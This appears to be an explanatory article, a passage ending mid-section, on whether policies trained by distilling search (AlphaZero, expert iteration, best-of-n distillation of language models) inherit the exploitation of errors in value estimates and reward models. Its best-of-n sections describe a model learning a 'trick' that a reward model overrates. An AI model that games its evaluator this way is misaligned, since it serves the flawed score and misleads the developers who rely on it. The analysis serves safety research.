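# Policies Trained on Search: Do They Inherit the Exploitation of Value Estimates?

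## What does it mean to train a policy on the results of search?

A policy is a learned function that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. Given a board position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, and a program can play the most probable one. Search is slower because the program examines many possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluator, and then chooses a move based on those scores. In the best-known modern systems, the evaluator is a value estimate, a learned prediction of how well things will go from a given state.

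Developers often combine search with a trained policy. They run a search in many situations, record what it chose in each, and train the policy to give the same answers without searching. The resulting policy is fast and can be very strong. But search favours whatever the evaluator scores highest, so it tends to choose options that the evaluator has overrated, a fault called evaluator exploitation. The choices the policy learns from may include some of these mistakes. Whether the policy acquires the fault itself or only copies some of the mistakes depends on how it is trained.

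*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of search with an evaluator to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts. For decades the search was minimax, which tries every move and looks as far ahead as it can. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples continuations and deliberately leaves many moves unexamined. It worked much better than minimax in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo then added deep neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search and beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

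### One move by tree search

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, uses a simpler search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes it in full. One neural network takes in the board and outputs a vector p of move probabilities (the policy) and a number v between −1 and +1 (the value estimate). The search builds a tree of positions. For each move a from each position s in the tree, it stores a visit count N, a total value W, an average value Q = W/N, and the prior probability P that the policy gave the move.

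The search consists of many short simulations. Each starts at the current position and works down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have scored well so far. The other term favours moves with a high probability under the policy and few visits, and it shrinks for a move each time the search visits it.

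Suppose a position has only three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The policy gave A a higher probability than B, but B has scored better and now has the largest sum, so the next simulation goes through B. It follows the same rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called the leaf. The network evaluates the leaf once. The move probabilities it outputs become the priors for the moves from the leaf, and the value it outputs, say +0.6 for the player who is choosing, becomes the score of the simulation.

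The next step is backup, in which the search goes back up the path and adds the new score to the statistics of every move along it. B's total rises from 1.5 to 2.1 and its visits from 5 to 6, so its average rises to 0.35. Because Q is an average, one bad evaluation among many does limited harm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the biggest errors up to the root. But errors that are all in the same direction will not cancel, however many the search averages.

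When the simulations run out, the search turns its visit counts into a distribution over moves, written π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharp the distribution is. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. If the three averages in the example stay near 0.10, 0.35 and −0.20, a search of 800 simulations ends with roughly 65 visits for A, 730 for B and 5 for C. At τ = 1, this raises B's probability from 30% under the original policy to about 91%.

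It may seem odd to use visits and not the averages themselves, but the visits turn out to be a compromise between the averages and the prior. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit distribution tracks the solution of

maximize over y: qᵀy − λ·KL(p, y)

where y is any distribution over the moves, q holds the average values, and KL measures how far y has strayed from the policy's prior p. The weight λ on staying close to the prior falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. With three moves and c = 1 it is about 0.21 after 16 simulations and 0.035 after 800. So a brief search returns something close to the policy it started from, and a long one returns mostly what the value estimates imply. The longer the training search, the more of the policy's lesson comes from the value estimates, errors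 included.

Go programmers usually measure the size of a search in visits, the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. With one visit, the policy acts without search.

### Expert iteration and distillation

A search like this leaves nothing behind once the game is over. If a similar position comes up tomorrow, the program must work it out again. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, proposed a way to keep the result, which they called expert iteration. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network. Each round has four steps:

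1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records its answer.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those answers.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search as its guide, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. Their first expert had no learned value estimate. It scored a leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game and seeing who won, and it did this 10,000 times for each decision.

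Anthony, Tian and Barber trained one network to predict only the move the search chose and another to match how the search distributed its visits across moves. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on visits was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) Visit counts show how close the runner-up was, so the network learns which mistakes do little harm. It also learns how strongly the search preferred each move, whether or not that preference was sound.

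After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network, using no lookahead, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, which ran 10,000 simulations a move. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games.

Step 3 is a case of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a search. The result is called an amortized policy because the search is done once, for training, and the policy uses what it learned from the results in every later decision without repeating the search.

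Policies vary considerably in how much of the search they absorb. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) took networks from three points in one training run on Hex and added an 800-simulation tree search to each. The search added 481 points to the network from early in training, 244 at about the halfway mark and 171 at the end. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate tournaments, and search may simply have less to improve in a stronger player. Still, the shrinking gain is what one would expect if the network had absorbed more and more of what a search would find.

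### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero and its generalization AlphaZero run expert iteration at a much larger scale, and they learn the value estimate alongside the policy. DeepMind developed the method independently of the Hex work. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays itself, with an 800-simulation search for every move. To keep the search from ignoring a move altogether, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the current position. At the end of a game the rules supply a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program stores every position from the game with two labels, the search distribution π and the result z, and trains the network to reduce

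(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term measures how far the value estimate v was from the actual result. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the policy's, and it is smallest when p equals π. In the three-move example, it is about 1.15 with the policy's old probabilities and 0.32 once the policy matches the search. The last term penalizes large network weights θ to reduce overfitting. Its λ is a fixed constant, unrelated to the λ in the formula of Grill and colleagues. The updated network then plays the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way in nine hours.

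The policy learns from the search, while the value learns from the result of the game. Suppose the program played B in the example position, where the network had estimated its value at +0.3, and went on to lose. The value error is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, so training lowers v. Training also moves the policy towards 91% for B, just as it would after a win, because the policy's term does not include z.

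Losing a game can still change the policy indirectly. The loss lowers the value estimate for similar positions, so later searches give B fewer visits, and the policy then learns to imitate those searches. The policy and the value also share most of the network's layers, so training either one changes the features available to the other. Neither effect involves comparing the policy's own choice with the outcome.

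The designer chooses which games supply z. AlphaGo Zero uses results from games played with full search. Anthony, Tian and Barber lacked the compute to generate enough games that way, so they trained their value network on games that the apprentice played without search.

The training loss has separate terms for policy and value, so it does not require the two to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. The program played perfectly, but its value estimates were badly wrong in many positions, and some confidently predicted a loss where a win was available. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In many such cases the policy still chose the winning move, so an error in the value estimate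 does not always appear in the policy, at least in a game this small. Grupen and colleagues add that search can hide the disagreement, since the program as a whole may play well while one of its parts is wrong.

### Why the question arose

Interest in what such a policy inherits comes largely from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. An argument that circulated in that field in 2022 concerns agents that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly. Suppose designers want an agent to produce diamonds. They build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and an agent that aims to find the plan with the highest rating. Any realistic evaluator makes mistakes, and among a vast number of possible plans, a few will get enormous ratings because of a mistake rather than because they would yield many diamonds. The agent has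 every reason to choose one of these plans. It is, in effect, searching for the evaluator's errors, and it gets better at finding them as it considers more plans.

In a parable that makes the same point, one child wants to work hard at school, and another wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike when young, but as the second child comes to understand his mother better, he finds ways to raise her rating that have nothing to do with schoolwork.

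The argument's proponents say it applies only to how a finished agent makes decisions, and only when the agent's main aim is a high rating from an evaluator. It doesn't cover using an evaluator to train an agent, or an agent for which the evaluator's rating is only one consideration. It also doesn't cover a person who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun.

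AlphaZero is hard to place on either side of this boundary. When it searches, it does something like what the argument describes, looking through continuations for those its value estimate rates highly. The same network can also pick a move without search, and then it doesn't use the value estimate at all, though it learned its move preferences from millions of searches that did. The argument applies fairly naturally to the program with search but leaves open what to think of the policy that the search trained.

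Some safety researchers regard a policy that answers at once as the safer design, since it doesn't search for high scores when it acts. Critics of the 2022 argument have pointed out that an agent is not safe just because it weighs only two or three plans, since a strong selection process may have shaped whatever produced those plans. This objection closely fits a distilled policy, because the policy is the product of a search for high scores during training.

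### Three things that "inheriting" can mean

People who ask whether a policy inherits the exploitation of value estimates may mean any of three faults. A policy can have one without the others, and different evidence would reveal each.

A copied choice is an action that the policy takes because an evaluator error led the training search to pick it. If move B in the example is a blunder but the value estimate wrongly scores the positions after it at +0.35, the search gives B 91% of its visits, and the policy trained on that figure then plays B without any search. A possible case comes from AlphaGo Zero, whose preferred corner sequence ten hours into training included a weak move that it later abandoned. Silver and colleagues do not trace that preference to the value estimate, so it may not be a copied choice. Researchers could in principle establish one by saving the policy from before and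 after training, the search's visit counts and the value estimates, then checking the move against a much deeper search or a solved game.

The policy and the value estimate can share a blind spot without one copying the other, because both learn from the same self-play games. If neither player ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the games contain no examples of it, and both outputs have to be extrapolated from other positions. An outside opponent can exploit the resulting errors. Superhuman Go programs have lost this way to odd-looking play that amateurs can easily counter. Self-play is poor at exposing such a fault because the program meets only opponents that share it. Finding it requires an opponent trained or chosen to look for it, and the tic-tac-toe results are a reason to test the policy and the value estimate separately.

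Learned search would be the most far-reaching of the three. It is a procedure inside the policy's network that compares possible futures and could find new evaluator errors in new situations. Suppose a Go position is unlike anything in training and two groups of stones are in danger. In a single pass, the network might work through what follows from saving each group, evaluate both outcomes by some internal standard, and choose the one that this standard overrates. The policy could not have copied that choice, because no search made it during training. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has about 80 layers, which is enough for several steps of computation but does not prove that those steps occur. The moves alone can't prove it either, because a policy that has memorized enough patterns could make the same ones. To distinguish learned search from memorized patterns, researchers have to examine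 the network's internal activity and test whether changing a represented future changes the move.

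## How does an error in the value estimate reach the trained policy?

An error in the value estimate affects the trained policy only if two things happen. First, the error must change which action the search chooses. Then the policy, which trains on millions of such choices, must learn the changed one. Many errors don't meet both conditions, but a few kinds meet them quite reliably.

### Why the best-rated option tends to be overrated

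Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial.

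The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Write V for the estimates and μ for the true values. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. The last expression averages zero, since the estimate of j is unbiased. So the first expression, the error in the winning estimate, averages zero or more.

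If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the winner's average error is the expected largest of n draws:

| Options compared | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figures up to 100 come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, and the last from Grossmann (2022), *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*. The growth is slow, since going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only about 0.7. But normally distributed errors are a mild case, and an evaluator that is occasionally wrong by a huge amount would make a longer search much more dangerous.

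The winner's value is overestimated most when all the options are equally good, but then any choice is as good as another. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and in 2007 they corrected a simulation error in their first figures. With Δ = 1, the winner's average error is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. With Δ = 3, the error falls to 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. In his post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not in itself a bad choice. An error in the value estimate can affect the policy only if it changes how the search weighs the options.

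The effect of errors in the value estimate depends a good deal on how correlated they are across options. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and an overrated option is then chosen. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option is overrated only half the time, and its estimate is right on average. In a game, a value estimate that overrates the positions after every legal move by 0.2 does not change the ranking of the moves.

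Averaging doesn't remove errors shared by the positions below a single move. Suppose a tree search makes 100 evaluations below a move, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.3. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 0.03. But if all 100 are too high by 0.3, the average is too high by 0.3. So the errors that still affect the search's choice of move are mostly ones that apply to many related positions reached through one move but not to those reached through competing moves.

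### What holds the search back

The search does not simply take the best-rated move. Its visits track a distribution y that trades high ratings against a penalty, λ·KL(p, y), for departing from the policy's prior p. Grill and colleagues solved for y exactly:

y(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − q(a))

Here q(a) is the move's average rating in the search, and α is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is always larger than the highest rating. A move's share grows with its prior, and grows steeply as its rating approaches α. If the ratings have settled, the actual visit shares differ from this solution by at most (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For three moves and 800 simulations, this limit is about a quarter of a percentage point.

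The penalty gives some protection against the optimizer's curse. A move with low probability under the policy needs a clearly higher value estimate to get most of the search's visits, so a small error in its favour may have little effect.

Smith and Winkler similarly recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the true value, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate of +1 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to +0.2, while an estimate of +0.3 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to +0.29, so the second option ranks higher.

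A Bayesian prior has to contain information from somewhere other than the estimate it corrects, but in expert iteration the prior for each round is the policy trained on the previous round of search. If the value estimate overrated a move in that round, the prior already reflects the error, and the next search counts it again as though it were new evidence.

### How repeated rounds wear the brake away

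The double counting is easiest to see with the two distributions in the penalty swapped, giving λ·KL(new‖prior), where "new" is the distribution that the optimization produces. Developers usually use this form to train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The solution multiplies each action's prior probability by exp(q/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

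Take one overrated action and one ordinary action, and call the difference between their ratings the gap. The odds of the overrated action are its probability divided by the probability of the ordinary one. Each round then does the following:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap/λ)

Suppose the policy starts out giving the overrated action a probability of 1%, the gap is 1 and λ is 0.5. Each round then multiplies the action's odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds start at 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and rise to 0.075, 0.55 and 4.1 over three rounds. These odds correspond to probabilities of 7%, 36% and 80%, so after three rounds the policy usually takes an action that it almost never took at the start.

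AlphaZero's penalty runs in the other direction, KL(prior‖new), so the exponential formula does not apply to it exactly. Putting the same numbers into the solution of Grill and colleagues gives the right-hand column:

| Round | λ·KL(new‖prior) | λ·KL(prior‖new), as in AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 51% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% |
| 3 | 80% | 93% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% |

The same kind of drift occurs in AlphaZero's version, where each round multiplies the odds of the higher-rated move over the lower-rated one by (α − the lower rating)/(α − the higher rating), which is always more than 1. The first jump is much larger because this penalty is high mainly when the policy abandons moves that had high probability under the prior. The penalty stays low when the policy takes up a move that had low prior probability, as long as the old favourite keeps a fair share of the probability.

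Both columns depend only on the ratio of the gap to λ, which is 2 here, so a gap much smaller than 1 can produce the same percentages. For example, an 800-simulation search with c = 1 and only a few legal moves has a λ of about 0.035, so a gap of 0.07 would be enough, on a value scale that runs from −1 to +1. A smaller gap relative to λ has the same effect but takes more rounds. With the exponential rule, this example reaches even odds after (λ/gap)·ln(99) rounds, which is 2.3 rounds for a ratio of 2 and 23 rounds for a ratio of 0.2.

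Under the exponential rule, k rounds with penalty λ have the same effect as one round with penalty λ/k. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, because each round's distance is measured from the latest policy. If the developers measured it from the original policy instead, the penalty would limit the total, and the overrated action in the example would stay at 7% no matter how often they repeated the optimization. But expert iteration works because the prior changes between rounds. Keeping it fixed would also limit progress, because the multiplication that promotes an overrated action also promotes a good action that the original policy underestimated.

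These illustrative calculations rest on strong assumptions: the evaluator stays the same from round to round, the policy imitates the search exactly, and the gap is what remains after all the search's averaging. AlphaZero keeps training its evaluator on the results of games, so the gap may close before the odds have grown very far. The bad action can also take over completely only if the evaluator rates it above every alternative. If a good action has a higher rating, the bad one may gain for a few rounds and then fade.

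There is some experimental evidence that the effects of search accumulate over rounds, although it concerns the quality of the search rather than one particular error. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony and colleagues compared three search methods on Hex. When they added each method to the same finished networks, the differences were modest. Tree search was on average about 20 Elo points stronger than their new method, which was about 65 points stronger than plain Monte Carlo search. They then used each method as the expert for a full training run. They report that the differences compounded as the better or worse experts were applied repeatedly, so that the resulting networks differed clearly in strength even without search.

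### The same arithmetic in best-of-n selection

Language models often use a much simpler search called best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to produce such answers in a single attempt. This distills a search into the model, as in AlphaZero, and repeated rounds have a similar effect.

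Let F(x) be the probability that a single answer from the model scores x or less. The best of n independent answers scores x or less only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. If the model learns to imitate this selection exactly, F(x)ⁿ describes its ordinary answers. A second round of best-of-n then gives (F(x)ⁿ)ⁿ, or F(x) to the power n². After k rounds the exponent is n^k, so the model answers as if it were picking the best of n^k answers from the original model, which is 1,024 answers after five rounds of best-of-4.

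Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains some trick that the reward model scores above everything else. In the first round, the chance that at least one of four answers contains the trick is 0.4%. If the model imitates the winners exactly, the share of its answers with the trick grows as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.4% |
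| 2 | best of 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 23% |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 64% |

This process compares at most four answers at a time. If all the answers were equally good and the errors in their scores were normally distributed, the winner's average error would rise from about 1.0 standard deviations after the first round to about 3.2 after the fifth.

Sessa and colleagues use the result as a design principle. They point out that n acts as regularization, and that a very large n will eventually lead the model to over-optimize the reward model. A large n also makes training require more computation and become more sensitive to errors in estimating where an answer ranks. So they propose a small n, such as 2, and repeated rounds that update the starting policy as training proceeds. Each round then takes less computation and is more stable, but the small n does not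 limit the total amount of selection. Ten exact rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-1,024, so the total depends on when the person running the training decides to stop.

One advantage of best-of-n over the exponential rule is that it uses only the ranking of the answers. An answer with an absurdly high score counts for no more than one that narrowly comes first, and no answer can become more than n times as likely in a single round. Under the exponential rule, a score gap ten times as large raises the multiplier to the tenth power. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on ranks makes their method more robust to exploitation of the reward model. That seems plausible for rare, enormous errors, but relying on ranks would not help in the example above, where the trick only has to come first.

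### Which errors survive imitation

This section has so far assumed that the policy imitates the search perfectly, but real policies do not. In Anthony and colleagues' first Hex experiments, the network initially failed to predict the search's move in about 47% of positions, though with more data it matched the search's strength. Many of the missed predictions probably involved moves of nearly equal strength. Some may have been improvements, because the search's random playouts must have made its choices noisy.

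Imitation can remove noise because the policy covers a huge number of situations with one set of weights and treats many of them as roughly the same. If the policy can't tell a group of positions apart, it must give the same move probabilities in all of them, and its training loss is lowest when those probabilities are the average of the search's distributions over the group.

Take 100 such positions in which defending is the right choice. In 95 of them, the search gives an attacking move 10% of its visits. In the other five, the value estimate happens to be badly wrong, and the attack gets 90%. The policy learns the average:

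0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

A program that plays the most probable move will defend in all 100 positions. The five mistakes have slightly changed the policy's probabilities, but not the move the program plays.

If the five positions instead share a feature the network can recognize, such as an unusual arrangement of stones, the policy can fit both groups by attacking 90% of the time when the arrangement is present and 10% when it is absent. It will also attack in new positions with that arrangement, including ones that no search has examined, so the error spreads beyond the few searches where it occurred.

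Which of the two happens depends on the network as well as the error. A larger network can tell more positions apart, so it can reproduce more of the search's mistakes and more of its good exceptions. If the attack had been an excellent move in those five positions, but the network could not distinguish them from the others, averaging would have removed it just as thoroughly. A network that trains many times on a small set of positions may also memorize them individually, but errors stored that way matter only if the same positions come up again.

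Most errors in a learned value estimate are probably tied to recognizable features of the position. A neural network computes the estimate from such features, so when it is wrong about one position, it is likely to be wrong in the same direction about others with similar features. AlphaZero's policy and value estimate share most of their layers, so many of the features that cause errors in the value estimate are already available to the policy when it learns from the resulting searches. Random playouts are different because much of their error comes from chance in the particular games simulated. The Hex network matched its noisy teacher, but this therefore doesn't show that imitation would remove a learned evaluator's errors equally well.

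### How random errors can turn into a systematic preference

Purely random errors in the value estimate can seriously harm a distilled policy if the evaluator is less reliable about some kinds of option than others, even when its errors average zero for every kind. If all options are equally hard to evaluate, random errors are harmless because they give the policy no feature to learn.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of Smith and Winkler's paper, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are unbiased but noisy, because each is the true count plus the roll of one 20-sided die minus the roll of another. One of these nine estimates is 60, so its box looks like the best choice, but all nine boxes actually contain 45 coins.

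Suppose a policy is trained on a search that compares ten options in every situation. Five are of a kind that the evaluator rates unreliably, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The other five are of a familiar kind, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and their true value is 0.5 higher. The best rating among the familiar five is usually about 0.12 above their true value. Each unreliable option has a 73% chance of being rated below that level, so the chance that all five are is 0.73⁵, or about 21%. The search therefore picks one of the worse options about 79% of the time.

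The search chooses from the worse five options so often mainly because the value estimates differ in reliability. If all ten options had errors of standard deviation 1, it would choose from the worse five only about 30% of the time.

If the policy can recognize the two kinds of option, it will learn to choose the unreliable kind 79% of the time. More training data won't correct this, because the search really does choose that kind 79% of the time. The rating errors are random and average zero for each kind, so averaging the ratings over many situations would correctly put the familiar kind 0.5 ahead. But the policy averages the search's choices instead. The search takes the highest-rated option in each situation, so the noisier ratings of the unreliable kind lead the policy to prefer it.

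If the policy also proposes the options the search considers, another round can strengthen its preference for unreliable ones. Suppose the newly trained policy proposes eight unreliable options and two familiar ones, roughly in line with what it has learned. The search then picks an unreliable option about 93% of the time.

Like the earlier examples, this one is idealized. It assumes that the evaluator never improves, that errors are independent between options, that the policy imitates the search exactly and that the search rates each option once. A tree search would reduce the independent part of the error by returning to the options that looked best. But the example's central condition, that the search compares estimates of very unequal quality, is realistic. In the tic-tac-toe study by Grupen and colleagues, the value estimate was least accurate in positions that training had rarely or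 never visited, so the condition holds when a search compares familiar with unfamiliar lines of play.

Smith and Winkler's correction would address this by discounting unreliable ratings more heavily, but it requires an estimate of how reliable each rating is. AlphaZero's network outputs a single number for a position's value, with no estimate of how far off that number might be.

### What the classical error bounds guarantee

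Approximate policy iteration is an older framework in reinforcement learning theory for analyzing how much harm an imperfect value estimate can do. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to a new policy that acts on those estimates, and it is called approximate when the estimates are inexact. Anthony and colleagues describe expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration that looks several steps ahead instead of one. The usual analysis assumes that later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away counting γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

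In a single decision, if every rating is within ε of the true value, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The loss can reach 2ε when the evaluator underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. Repeating the choice with the same ratings can make the policy more likely to pick the worse option, as in the examples above, but it can't raise the loss above 2ε.

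In a task with many steps, the policy can make such a mistake at every step, and the value estimate changes each time the policy does. Suppose that the value estimate in each round is within ε of the current policy's true value in every state. The classical result, due to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, is that after many rounds

loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of an optimal policy and the value of the policy the method produced. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) proves a related bound for any finite number of rounds. The bound includes an extra term for the poor quality of the initial policy, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each round.

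So if the errors in the value estimates are bounded, the loss is bounded too, however long training continues. The effects of a bad start die out, and the bound falls to zero as the value estimates become exact. Without this guarantee, the examples with a fixed evaluator might suggest that repetition must end badly.

But this bound is usually too high to be informative. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies ε by 19,800. If values run from −1 to +1, no policy can lose more than 2, so the bound is uninformative unless the value estimate is accurate to about 0.0001 in every state. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) notes that one factor of 1/(1 − γ) may be removable if the policies converge, which would reduce the multiplier to 198. Go has no discounting, and the multiplier grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

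The bound is loose partly because it must hold even if every error pushes the policy in the most harmful direction at every step. Real errors may partly cancel, or occur where they change no decisions. The basic version also leaves out errors in learning the new policy. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) covers both these and errors in the value estimate. Expert iteration needs both because its policy imitates the search imperfectly.

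Requiring accuracy in every state is also unrealistic, since training measures error only on average over the states it samples. Later bounds use that average but must multiply it by a concentration coefficient, which reflects how much more often a policy can visit certain states than they appeared in the data used to measure the error. *Policy Search* (2013) identifies such a coefficient as a standard part of these guarantees, alongside the squared horizon term and the error itself. According to *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014), the coefficients can range from 1 to infinity.

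*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) argues that conservative policy iteration, which mixes only a little of the new policy into the old one in each round, has a smaller coefficient in its performance bound than the alternatives. This coefficient depends only on how well the training states cover those an optimal policy would visit.

The coefficient matters a lot in games because the opponent helps decide which positions occur. Suppose that one in 10,000 training positions is of a certain kind, and that the value estimate is off by 1 on those positions and exact on all others. Its average error in training is then 0.0001. If an opponent can steer the game so that half the positions are of that kind, they occur 5,000 times as often as in training, and the average error rises to 0.5.

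## Does learning from real outcomes remove the errors?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the evaluator stays the same from round to round. AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the result of every game, so an overrated move that keeps losing should drop out of later searches. This training can correct a policy that has copied such a move from search, but only in situations that the program reaches, and only if the outcome it trains on does not come from the evaluator itself.

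### How lost games correct an overrated move

In the three-move example, the search preferred move B, with an average value of 0.35, to move A, with 0.10. Suppose that the program wins only 30% of its games after B and loses the rest, so that B's true value is −0.4. Suppose also that each game played after B closes, on average, a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true value. After n games the estimate is then

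v = −0.4 + 0.75 × 0.9ⁿ

It falls below A's 0.10 after four games and reaches about zero after six.

The policy soon follows. After its earlier training, it gives B a probability of 91% and A 8%. If a new search of 800 simulations rates B at 0 and A at 0.10, the formula of Grill and colleagues gives B about 31% of the visits. Once the policy has been trained to match that share, the next search gives B about 9%. Repeated rounds of training can make a bad move more and more likely, but here they make it less likely.

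But more than half of the error in B's value remains, since the estimate is 0 and the true value is −0.4. The program now seldom plays B, so it gets few new results to learn from. Outcomes correct an overrated move quickly while it looks like the best move, and slowly after that. An underrated move gets even less correction, because the search avoids it from the start and the program rarely plays the games that would show it wins. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to its priors helps a little. Overall, learning from outcomes works best against overestimates, which are the errors that search exploits.

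The outcome of a self-play game is only partly independent of the network. The rules decide who won, but the same network guided the moves on both sides. Suppose B loses only to one precise reply, and the program finds this reply in one game out of ten. B then wins 90% of the time, and training moves the value estimate towards the average result of +0.8. That figure is accurate in self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who knows the reply.

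### What the value estimate learns from

A value target is the number that a value estimate is supposed to predict. AlphaZero's target is the final result of the game, which contains no estimate. But this target is noisy because one result labels every position in a game, so an excellent position gets −1 if the program blundered a hundred moves later.

MuZero, DeepMind's 2020 successor to AlphaZero, has to learn a model of the game because its designers do not supply the rules. It still uses final results for board games. Atari video games can go on for thousands of steps, so there its target is

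r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰v₁₀

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the points the program actually scored in the next ten steps, γ is a discount factor of 0.997, and v₁₀ is the value that MuZero's search estimates for the situation ten steps later. Building a target partly from the system's own estimates is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise and lets the system learn before the game is over, but about 97% of any error in v₁₀ passes into the target, because v₁₀ is multiplied by 0.997¹⁰.

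The opposite extreme from AlphaZero is training on a fixed learned score, such as a reward model that developers never update. If the score is too high for some trick, a network trained to predict it will overrate the trick too, and better training will make the network reproduce the error more closely. Further rounds select for high scores again without correcting the error.

The table compares how much of an error each target retains, assuming that the network fits its targets exactly and that all the estimates involved are wrong by the same amount:

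| Value target | Error left after one round | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Final result (AlphaZero) | 0% | 1 |
| Ten rewards, then an estimate, γ = 0.997 (MuZero on Atari) | 97% | 23 |
| One reward, then an estimate, γ = 0.99 (common in robot control) | 99% | 69 |
| Fixed learned score | 100% | never |

Bootstrapped targets eventually remove errors, because each round brings in some real reward. But the process is slow, and the system has to keep collecting real rewards in the situations it misjudges throughout.

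### AlphaZero checked against solved games

AlphaZero's targets should give the cleanest correction, so it is a good system for finding out which errors survive. Grupen and colleagues trained it on three games whose true values a computer can work out: ordinary tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four. They trained it for 500,000, 1.75 million and 7.5 million games respectively, using 25 search simulations per move in both versions of tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four.

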